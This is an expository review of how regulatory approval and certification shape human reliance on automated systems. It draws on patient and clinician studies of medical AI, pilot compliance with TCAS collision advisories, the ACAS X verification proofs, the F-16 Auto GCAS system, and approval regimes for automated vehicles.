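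Respondents gave the least weight to certification by their local hospital, though it could be the most relevant to their own visit. FDA approval establishes a baseline level of functioning, while a local hospital can check whether the AI works with its own patients and equipment. Respondents may have doubted that their local hospital had the expertise, and Bracic and colleagues agree that local review is the most affected by differences in resources. Still, a patient who trusts a distant certifier more than a competent local one may overlook problems that appear only locally.

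They also treated an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people no differently from one whose training data they knew nothing about. This may matter in diagnosing a rash, since there is evidence that accuracy differs between skin tones.

The respondents had far more information than most patients get, all of it in a short table. The table also gave an explicit "No" for unapproved AIs, whereas real patients would usually hear nothing about approval. Part of the 11.1 points may therefore come from suspicion of the unapproved AI rather than confidence in the approved one.

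### Whether patients count the same evidence twice

Approval made people more likely to choose a visit even though they had already read how well the AI performed. They may have counted the same evidence twice, since performance is a large part of what a regulator reviews. If a patient knows for certain that an AI diagnoses 90% of rashes correctly, learning that it is approved should not change that figure.

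But nobody told the respondents where the performance claims came from. Suppose a developer claims that its AI is 90% accurate, but the true figure is 75% if the developer has exaggerated. A patient who thinks the claim has a 60% chance of being true should expect an accuracy of 84%. If approval raises that chance to 90%, the expected accuracy rises to 88.5%. Approval would then be useful because it makes the claim more credible. It may also reassure patients about things that average accuracy doesn't cover, such as whether the manufacturer has to report faults.

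An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. If approval works by making claims credible, it should help an AI described as better than a specialist much more than one described as worse than a general practitioner, because developers have little reason to exaggerate how bad their products are. If people treat approval as a separate point in the AI's favour, it should help both about equally. The published effects are averages over all levels of performance, so they fit either explanation.

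Double counting could also happen when a product has several certificates. If the FDA and the Mayo Clinic both relied on the same test data, the second certificate should add less than the first. Bracic and colleagues note that their design cannot evaluate combinations of certificates. Their experiment, like the others with imaginary products, also cannot show whether approval makes trust more accurate.

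Patients can also give too little weight to evidence that an AI works. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between a specialist and an AI clinic for a possible case of leukaemia or sleep apnoea. Some read a version in which their own doctor cited studies in leading journals and said the AI was "proven more accurate" than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing the AI by 48%. About 47% of all respondents chose the AI, so the statement probably raised the share from roughly 42% to 52%. Nearly half of those who read the statement still chose the specialist, although the cost was the same. That choice is reasonable if they disbelieved the claim or valued something other than accuracy, but otherwise it is underreliance.

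### Approval and the wish for a second opinion

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often rapid heart rhythm. The 340 participants came from an American registry of research volunteers, and more than three-quarters had a university degree. In one experiment, participants compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

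Information about regulatory approval seems to affect whether people trust a device somewhat more than whether they would use it. It raised the probability of trusting a device by 19.3 percentage points, the largest effect of the eight items tested, but the probability of choosing to use it by only 13.3 points. Oversight by a health care provider (17.9 points), the AI's added value compared with usual care (15.6) and high performance (14.9) had larger estimated effects on use, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

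In the other experiment, the same participants read four labels one at a time. Approval information did not clearly affect whether they would trust the device's results, but it reduced their doubts about the device and their wish for a second opinion. The odds ratio for wanting a second opinion was 0.63, which would lower a 67% chance of wanting one to about 56%. Approval information also doubled the odds that participants would more strongly agree that the label gave them all the information they needed.

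Fewer second opinions would be a poor result if the device's alerts are often wrong, which can happen even when it is accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 wearers have atrial fibrillation, and the app detects 98 of them but also wrongly alerts 1% of the others. It will alert 98 people with the condition and 99 without it, so about half of the alerts will be false. Approval doesn't change that, and the labels in the experiment advised people to talk to their doctor after an alert. (Some participants may have taken "second opinion" to mean advice about whether to use the device at all.)

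External validation, which tests a device on patients whose data its developers did not use, raised the probability of trust by only 2.8 percentage points compared with internal validation. Yet it is good evidence that the stated performance will hold for new patients. Trust did not measurably differ between developers who looked for safety problems in advance and those who reacted to them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such procedures are too abstract for people to connect with their own care. If so, patients may trust a device more because a regulator approved it, while giving almost no weight to the kind of evidence that would justify the approval.

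Approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people with high health literacy and 13.6 points among those with low health literacy. The elaboration likelihood model predicts the reverse, because people who find the rest of a label hard to follow should rely more on approval as a shortcut. But information about high performance also raised trust more in the high-literacy group (22.0 points against 11.1), so participants with low literacy may have read the labels less closely and chosen more at random.

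### What radiologists trust and what they still check

Approval might matter less to clinicians than to patients, because clinicians see a tool's output for many patients, can often check that output themselves and can read the published studies. The studies described here test this only indirectly, by asking clinicians what they trust or by varying other facts about a tool.

The program BoneXpert estimates a child's bone age, a measure of how mature the bones are, from an X-ray of the hand. Its maker, Visiana, designed it to replace the radiologist's own rating. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, asked European radiologists who used the program what was most important for trusting it. Respondents could choose several answers. Of the 97 who replied, 71% chose performance data and published studies, 48% chose regulatory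 conformance, such as the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union, and 46% chose the program's automatic rejection of images that it cannot interpret with confidence.

These radiologists were all customers, and about two-thirds of the people invited did not reply, so the survey provides little evidence about radiologists who distrusted the program enough not to use it. At least one author was also affiliated with Visiana. Regulatory conformance was a more common answer among those who let BoneXpert take over the rating completely (56%) than among the rest (43%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

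When asked whether they would let BoneXpert take over completely, 60% of the radiologists answered that they needed to look at the image for other abnormalities, such as skeletal dysplasias. Only 14% wanted to make sure that the bone age was right. Many had evidently stopped checking the part that BoneXpert does well, but kept looking for conditions that a bone age rating does not cover. The share who spent more than two minutes on each rating also fell, from 86% before they had the program to 21% afterwards.

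A partial guarantee requires this kind of selective checking, which seems to have needed no special label here. Radiologists already treat rating bone age and looking for disease as separate tasks, which probably makes the program's limits easy to remember. Nurses have no equally familiar reason to separate errors in a dose calculation from errors in the patient's weight used in it.

The CE mark gives little help in choosing between products, because every product legally on sale has one. In *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) had 114 German radiologists choose between hypothetical AI tools that differed in provider, application, quality, time savings and price, but not in certification. The radiologists considered time savings more important than detecting more anomalies. The type of provider (equipment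 manufacturer, established software company or start-up) made no significant difference to their choices. *From resistance to reliance*, by Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, includes institutional credibility among the many factors that shape radiologists' trust, which suggests that reputation does have some effect.

Radiologists may not be able to see the evidence that supported a product's CE mark. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 173 commercial products, reports that manufacturers must provide clinical evidence to obtain the mark, but this evidence is not public. In 2020, only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology had supporting evidence in peer-reviewed journals. For the other 64, radiologists had to rely on the mark, the seller's claims or their department's own tests.

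### Telling physicians more about a tool

More information about a tool does not necessarily change how physicians see it. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 American physicians a five- or ten-sentence description of an imaginary decision aid called MedAssist. The extra sentences covered where developers had built and trained the AI, what data they had used, and its AUC (a standard measure of how well a tool separates patients who have a condition from those who do not), but did not mention approval.

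The longer description had no clear effect on physicians' confidence in their decisions or on whether they thought MedAssist had improved the patient's care. The 95% confidence interval for the care rating runs from about −0.15 to +0.23 on a five-point scale, so a large effect is unlikely. These physicians had to work out what an AUC meant for their patient, whereas respondents in the rash experiment read that an AI was "better than a specialist". The physicians also received all of the information in one block, so opposite reactions to different facts could have cancelled out. An approval statement is shorter and easier to interpret, and might have had more effect.

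The type of decision seemed to matter more. Physicians deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant trusted MedAssist less, and relied more on their own examination, than those deciding whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 57 clinicians in emergency and intensive care. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% would for critically ill patients in intensive care.

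A single approval could cover a tool's use with both kinds of patient, so clinicians who vary their trust in this way are making a distinction that the approval does not make. They may be right to do so even if the tool is equally accurate for both, because it is worth checking more often when an error would do more harm. But greater harm from an error is no reason to think that errors are more common, and asking clinicians how much they trust a tool does not show whether they are concerned about the harm or the frequency of errors.

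### What clinicians do when the tool is wrong

Clinicians can notice that a recommendation looks doubtful and still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

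Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. This rejection rate is slightly uncertain because 50 missing answers, all from a group with a 45-second limit, counted as rejections. Without those, participants rejected 13% of the correct recommendations and accepted 52% of the wrong ones.

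Overall, they made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted all the advice and 52% if they had rejected it all. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

As in the radiographer's case, whether a favourable label would help them depends on how good the tool is. If they treated a tool that is right 95% of the time the same way, they would reject about 156 correct recommendations in every 1,000 and accept 25 wrong ones. Underreliance would then be much more common than overreliance, and a certificate that encouraged them to accept more advice could help, unless accepting a wrong recommendation did far more harm than rejecting a correct one. In practice, they would probably accept more advice from a better tool even without a certificate.

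These figures come from a small pilot study with invented cases, and the researchers did not independently verify that the participants were nurses or physicians. Specialists may behave differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Küper and colleagues (2025), in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. But Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that substantial groups of both radiologists and physicians with less expertise in radiology repeatedly followed it.

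*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Wrong advice reduced performance in nine of the ten studies that examined its effect. Clinicians with more favourable attitudes towards AI were generally more inclined to accept its recommendations. This suggests that a guarantee could increase the harm from errors if it improves clinicians' attitudes without helping them recognise bad advice.

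The four factors researchers had studied most were clinical expertise, explanations, the correctness of the advice and clinicians' prior attitudes. The review does not discuss regulatory approval as a factor. The closest findings are about other kinds of reassurance. In one study, telling clinicians how well the AI performed increased their trust. In another, clinicians made better diagnoses overall when they could see how certain the AI was, but worse ones when it appeared highly certain. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this may be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation and look less for other information. A certificate might have a similar effect, although it usually applies to a whole product rather than a single diagnosis.

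Clinicians' reliance on AI may also depend on when they see its recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. However, one study in the review found that clinicians and AI performed better together when the recommendation came first. The two findings are compatible, because deferring to an AI improves decisions when the AI is usually right and the clinician is often wrong.

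The evidence from actual practice is limited, since only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Only one study followed how decisions changed over time. Twelve used simulated AI, which lets researchers choose when errors occur, but those errors may differ from a real product's. Only five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, so most could not show whether a change in trust had altered decisions for better or worse.

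### Overrides in practice and the law on decision support

Hospitals can record how often clinicians override a tool, but that rate is hard to interpret. In the BoneXpert survey, 83% of radiologists reported overriding the program in fewer than 5% of cases or never. By contrast, Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of drug interaction alerts.

We can't tell from either figure whether clinicians relied on the tool appropriately. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter, and physicians override 900. They may have acted on all 50 important alerts and 50 trivial ones, or they may have missed most of the important ones. Someone has to review the cases and decide which alerts deserved action. A low override rate could likewise mean that the program is excellent or that nobody is checking its output.

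Clinicians can also reject AI advice so consistently that it has no effect. Jackson and colleagues describe real deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. A credible guarantee might have helped if those recommendations were better than the clinicians' own judgements, but it could have done harm if they were worse.

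American law also relies on clinicians to check some tools. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues note that the FDA's responsibilities are clearer for systems that diagnose on their own than for tools that advise clinicians. A physician may therefore not know which of their tools the FDA has reviewed.

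The exemption makes sense if clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation can recognise a bad one. Seeing the reasons sometimes helps them do this, but it can also persuade them that they don't need to check. In two of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

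## How pilots use certified collision avoidance systems

Pilots have seconds to respond to an instruction from a collision avoidance system, and international rules normally require them to follow it, whereas clinicians can usually take a few minutes over an AI's recommendation and are free to reject it. Radar stations record both the instruction to the pilot and what the aircraft does next, so researchers can measure reliance on a certified system on ordinary flights.

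### From traffic alert to resolution advisory

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is compulsory worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If one is a potential threat, the pilots get a traffic alert, which helps them find the other aircraft but suggests no manoeuvre. If the threat becomes more serious, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit their vertical speed. "Climb, climb" means they should climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and "Level off, level off" means they should bring their vertical speed to zero. Many cockpit displays also mark the vertical speeds to avoid in red and the required speed in green.

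EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, sets out what pilots must do. They must respond to the first advisory within five seconds and to any later one within 2.5 seconds, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over an advisory. According to Drozdowski in *ACAS Bulletin 22*, an air traffic controller's instruction does not take priority over an advisory.

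Under international rules, pilots may not ignore an advisory just because they see another aircraft, since they are unlikely to be able to confirm that it is the one TCAS is reacting to. American rules are looser. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, note that crews in the United States may disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep a safe distance from it.

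### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could assess the pilots' response to 1,032 of them. The original method counted an advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, within a tolerance, eight seconds after the advisory. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction in response to 34%.

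When the first edition came out in 2020, FlightGlobal reported that the international associations of pilots and controllers were dismayed by the trend in these figures. But the original method ignored how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending when the advisory arrived.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. The designers of TCAS assume that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, this pilot has been slowing the climb for three seconds and is still going up at about 650 feet per minute. The original method could therefore count a response that exactly matched the designers' assumptions as flying in the opposite direction. In many of the "opposite" cases, aircraft had a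 high vertical speed when the advisory came.

Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Revised method, 8 seconds | Revised method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
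| Too weak | 24% (includes no response) | 17% (includes no response) | 31% | 28% |
| No response | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The apparent improvement between 8 and 12 seconds disappears under the revised method, so it probably reflects the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed more than pilots changing their minds late. Michalski and Drozdowski want data from aircraft recorders before deciding which method is better. The revised method seems fairer, since the original counts pilots as disobedient even when they do what the designers expect.

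Even in the revised figures, nearly half of the responses fell short of the standard or overshot it. Pilots complied least with advisories that called for a climb or descent. Only 31% were following them after eight seconds, and about a quarter had not responded at all.

Other researchers have reported higher compliance, mostly because they used a different test. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters in the United States between 2008 and 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this more lenient test, 56% complied, or 62% when they left out approaches to parallel runways. An aircraft that was already climbing when TCAS issued a climb advisory could meet the test without the pilot doing anything.

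*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a simulator study at Georgia Tech in which pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. If that average covers all runs, pilots in the other 32% were out of compliance for an average of only about a tenth of the advisory.

EUROCONTROL also ran an online survey, and 3,800 pilots from 90 countries replied. From their answers, it estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories.

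| Evidence | What counted as compliance | Share complying |
|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL's pilot survey | The pilot did not recall failing to follow the advisory | About 89% |
| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | In compliance throughout the advisory | 68% of runs |
| Londner and Moss, American radar | 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds (climb and descend only) | 56% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, European radar | On course for the required vertical speed after 8 seconds (climb and descend only) | 31% |

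Pilots who climb too gently may well remember following the advisory, which would explain part of the gap between the survey and the radar. The survey also relied on volunteers admitting to something the rules forbid, so some may have kept quiet. The 9% who did not respond and the 1% who did the opposite are the relevant figures for whether pilots ignore TCAS, but the 55% is the relevant one for whether TCAS gets the response its designers assume.

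### Why pilots do not follow advisories

The radar data don't record why pilots didn't follow advisories, so low compliance is not necessarily a sign of distrust. The best evidence about their reasons comes from EUROCONTROL's survey, in which 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an advisory.

| Reason | Pilots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft or avoided it by eye | 59 | 45% |
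| The advisory ended before they could respond | 20 | 15% |
| Close to the ground | 14 | 11% |
| Did not trust the system | 6 | 5% |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% |
| Conflicting instruction from a controller | 5 | 4% |
| All other reasons | 21 | 16% |

Only six pilots mentioned distrust, but ignoring an alert because of visual contact is also partly a matter of trust. A pilot who sees an aircraft, judges that it will pass safely and ignores "climb, climb" trusts their own eyes more than TCAS. Pilots may also find it easier to admit "I had the traffic in sight" than "I didn't believe the system". The survey therefore shows that few pilots distrust TCAS in general, but not how many trust it less than their own judgement during an alert.

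Visual contact explains more of the noncompliance near the ground than at cruising height. Of the 58 pilots who gave it as their reason and also reported their height, 32 were below 3,000 feet and only six were above 20,000. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots complied with climb and descend advisories no better at high altitude. By the original method, pilots above 29,000 feet followed just 11 of 68 advisories, so something other than visual contact must be contributing to noncompliance there.

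Some of the poor responses to "level off" are just slow. In one group of 66 pilots whose response was too weak after eight seconds, 35 were following the advisory properly four seconds later. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots put off levelling until they reach the altitude their controller has assigned. Slowness doesn't explain well why some pilots don't respond to "climb" at all. After eight seconds, 35 pilots had not responded. The advisory soon ended for 13 of them. By 12 seconds, 20 of the other 22 had still not responded and two had begun to move the wrong way. These pilots had either not understood the instruction or decided against following it.

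TCAS advisories rarely conflict with air traffic controllers' instructions, but such conflicts can be deadly. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The version of TCAS then in service failed to reverse its advisories in such cases if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as they converged. The current version, 7.1, detects when one aircraft is not complying and reverses the other's advisory, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

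Pilots have also misunderstood advisories. Before version 7.1, the most common one was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", an instruction to reduce the rate of climb or descent. Many pilots increased it instead. Designers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre. The older version was fully approved, but its wording could lead a crew to fly the wrong manoeuvre even when its logic had chosen correctly.

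Pilots get little practice responding to TCAS advisories in flight, because advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, put the rate at one per 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every eight years, so almost everything a pilot knows about responding to TCAS has to come from training. Most pilots train for it every year, but not in a way that resembles the real event. Of the pilots who had followed their advisory, 46% said that instructors warned them beforehand that a simulator exercise would include one, compared with 58% of those who had not. The difference is larger than chance would easily produce, but airlines that don't warn their pilots may also train them better in other ways.

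The simulator study supports this explanation. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. If pilots had mainly lacked information about the other aircraft, a better display should have helped. Pritchett and Fleming also found that having the aircraft fly the advisory automatically raised the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

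Crews sometimes fly without the full protection of TCAS. In two weeks of data on 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 on which TCAS was in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no resolution advisories. They think most of these crews selected that mode by mistake. The display still shows surrounding traffic in this mode, so a crew may not notice that it has lost most of the protection. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was not working or not switched on, which the rules allow for a limited number of days.

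### Whether pilots ignore the right advisories

Pilots might reasonably ignore some advisories, since many turn out to be unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of advisories involved aircraft already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and another 12% came on approaches to parallel runways. A pilot who learns from this experience will expect the next advisory to be unnecessary too.

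American pilots seem to respond differently depending on the situation. On parallel approaches, only 7% responded to TCAS advisories to reverse their vertical direction. Nearly all of these advisories were to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing, and they were often triggered by an aircraft the crew could see. Away from parallel runways, 47% of pilots responded to advisories that reversed their direction, compared with about 68% for those that did not, though the 68% includes aircraft already moving in the advised direction.

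Pilots' reliance on collision avoidance systems changes from one situation to the next, which is a kind of temporal specificity. Calibrated reliance would also have to match the danger, and Londner and Moss have evidence that pilots' reliance does not. They simulated almost four million encounters designed to be dangerous and used radar data to set each pilot's probability of responding. Encounters in which pilots were less likely than average to respond accounted for more than half of the collision risk.

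An average compliance rate can therefore make TCAS look safer than it is. Suppose that a response to an advisory always prevents a collision, and that pilots respond to 90% of advisories in one half of all encounters and 42% in the other half, for an average of 66%. Of 100 encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, an analyst who uses the average would expect 34 to still do so. But if 80 of the 100 come from the half with poor compliance, about 48 will.

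Pilots can't infer these statistics from their own experience. A crew that has had three advisories in a career, all of them unnecessary, has learned almost nothing about advisories given in real danger. This is a good argument for the strict international rule, which requires pilots to follow every advisory because they cannot tell which ones matter.

### ACAS X and a proof that assumes obedience

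ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II. It looks up its advice in a large table of numbers, whereas TCAS II applies hand-written rules. To make the table, a computer uses a statistical model of how aircraft move to find the advice that best balances avoiding collisions with avoiding unnecessary alerts. Engineers cannot check such a table by reading it, which makes it a good candidate for formal verification.

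Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved from which starting positions and speeds a given advisory keeps two aircraft out of a forbidden zone around each other, shaped like an ice hockey puck. Researchers usually define a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on and that the pilot follows the advisory, changing vertical speed at no less than a set acceleration until the aircraft reaches the advised speed. An extended version allows for a delay before the pilot responds.

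The team then compared the theorem with the advice in a development version of ACAS X and found counterexamples, in which the system's advice did not guarantee safety even if the pilot obeyed. Engineers can use these counterexamples even if pilots never learn of them. The later proofs by Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer allow the other aircraft to manoeuvre freely, within limits. They show that some manoeuvre by the pilot's own aircraft will always avoid a collision under the stated conditions, but the pilot still has to fly it.

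A simplified case shows how much depends on this. Two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from their closest point, and only one has a collision avoidance system. It tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. At a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft needs about 3.1 seconds to reach that speed, which costs it about 39 feet compared with reaching it at once. A pilot who reacts after r seconds therefore gains about

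25 × (20 − r) − 39 feet.

| Pilot's response | Height gained at the closest point |
|---|---|
| Reacts after 5 seconds, climbs at 1,500 feet per minute | 336 feet |
| Reacts after 10 seconds, climbs at 1,500 feet per minute | 211 feet |
| Reacts after 15 seconds, climbs at 1,500 feet per minute | 86 feet |
| Reacts after 5 seconds, climbs at only 500 feet per minute | 121 feet |
| Does not respond | 0 feet |

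The advice is the same in every row. With the standard response, the aircraft easily clears the 100-foot limit, but if the pilot hesitates for 15 seconds, it ends up inside the zone. If the pilot responds promptly but too gently, as nearly a third did in the European data, it clears the limit by only 21 feet. The theorem applies to the first row, where the pilot gives the standard response. That assumption can fail, like the assumption about the brakes on a wet road, because pilots' responses vary.

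If pilots obey some advisories more readily than others, the advisory that works best when obeyed may not prevent the most collisions. Suppose that descending would avoid a collision 99% of the time if the pilot obeyed, and climbing 95% of the time. A system designed on the assumption that pilots always obey would advise a descent. But if pilots in that situation obey 60% of descend advisories and 80% of climb advisories, advising a descent avoids about 59% of collisions and advising a climb avoids 76%. Londner and Moss raise this possibility as a reason to design such systems around how pilots behave.

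Automating the response is one way to satisfy the assumption that advisories will be followed. Most modern Airbus types can fly a TCAS advisory automatically if the autopilot is on, or show the pilot exactly what to fly if it is off. EUROCONTROL considered this feature the only measure available on the flight deck that could reduce the harm once a pilot fails to follow an advisory.

### Whether pilots know about the proof

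No published evidence shows that airline pilots know about the ACAS X proofs, or that anyone has asked them whether they do. EUROCONTROL's survey covered pilots' training, displays, actions and reasons for those actions, but not their beliefs about how engineers had tested or certified TCAS. Most pilots have probably not read a paper on theorem proving, and their training concentrates on what to do when an advisory sounds.

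If pilots did hear of the proof, the effect might be better than in most of the cases considered so far. A driver who reads too much into a proof about braking stops watching the road, which removes a safeguard. But the main assumption of the ACAS X proof is that pilots follow the system's advice promptly, and a pilot who believes the advice is always right will do that. Pilots now respond too weakly more often than they overreact, so some extra faith in the advice would probably help.

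Crews and controllers might take less care to keep aircraft apart if they came to treat collision avoidance systems as an ordinary way of doing so. The pilots' and controllers' associations told airlines that these alerts are a "last resort". Pilots also should not follow an advisory in some situations, such as during a stall warning, and a pilot who thinks the advice is infallible might be slower to recognise them.

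### An automatic system that fighter pilots accepted

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself, so it doesn't depend on pilots obeying a warning. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time. The Air Force began equipping its F-16s with it in 2014, mainly to save pilots who lose consciousness or lose track of where the ground is.

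Pilots rely on this system by leaving it on and letting it act. Fighter pilots had reasons to be wary, since an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft in the formation. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) link test pilots' trust in the system to an algorithm that avoided nuisance activations, a recovery manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated and verified the system's reliability. An earlier case study of test pilots by Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) also pointed to the system's reputation and its fit with pilots' culture.

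Test evidence clearly mattered to these pilots, but they saw and felt it in flight rather than reading that a system had passed its tests. Test pilots are also unusual users because they can deliberately explore a system's limits and talk to the engineers who built it.

Operational pilots have less opportunity to do this. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. It concludes that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism, and that its record of saving lives had informed their trust. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Everyone in a squadron can understand a story about a pilot being saved as evidence of the system's performance, and the story concerns the same aircraft and kind of flying as their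 own.

Stories about pilots the system saved are a biased sample, however. Pilots who survive because of the system talk about it, but nobody tells stories about flights on which it did not activate or would have failed to act if needed. The stories show that the system can work, but to know how often it works, pilots would also need to hear about the crashes it did not prevent.

Two interview findings are less reassuring. Pilots tended to attribute faults in the system to hardware problems. They may be right, but this belief could also preserve their trust, as the explanations did for students who kept relying on a poor aid. The researchers also saw a risk that the display cue showing when an activation is close might change how pilots fly. Pilots who can see how much margin remains may be tempted to fly closer to the limit.

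Lyons, Ho and colleagues also surveyed 142 F-16 pilots in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016). The sample is large for such a small profession, but all the pilots flew with the same approved system, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the approval. The case studies and interviews have the same limitation. Pilots may rarely mention certification because it does not affect them, or because they take it for granted and would refuse to fly without it.

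Radar studies of TCAS also can't show how far compliance would fall without certification, because no comparable fleet flies the same system uncertified. Airliners and business jets carry collision avoidance systems built to the same standard, yet by the revised method airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and business pilots only 40%. Something other than certification must explain that gap, perhaps training or the kind of airspace. Researchers could still test the effect of a proof by telling half of the pilots in a routine simulator session about it, then giving all of them an unexpected advisory.

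## How drivers and the public respond to approved automated vehicles

Pilots should obey a collision avoidance system at once, but most drivers with automated steering should keep checking it. The assistance systems in ordinary cars can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. A few cars let the driver look away in certain conditions, and driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. How much reliance an approval justifies therefore depends on which of these three kinds of system it covers.

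### Who approves what

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed together, but the driver must supervise it. A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no human help within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain. A Level 5 system would need no human help anywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

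| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistance (Level 2) | No approval before sale; the manufacturer certifies the vehicle | Type approval | Type approval |
| Automation the driver may stop watching in set conditions (Level 3) | Manufacturer's certification, plus a permit in some states | Type approval | Listing under a 2018 law, later authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
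| Driverless taxis (Level 4) | Manufacturer's certification, plus permits in states such as California | Type approval, plus national permission to operate | Authorisation, plus a permit to carry passengers |

In the United States, nobody has to check before sale whether drivers will supervise a Level 2 system properly, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for driverless testing and deployment, relying mainly on evidence from the manufacturer.

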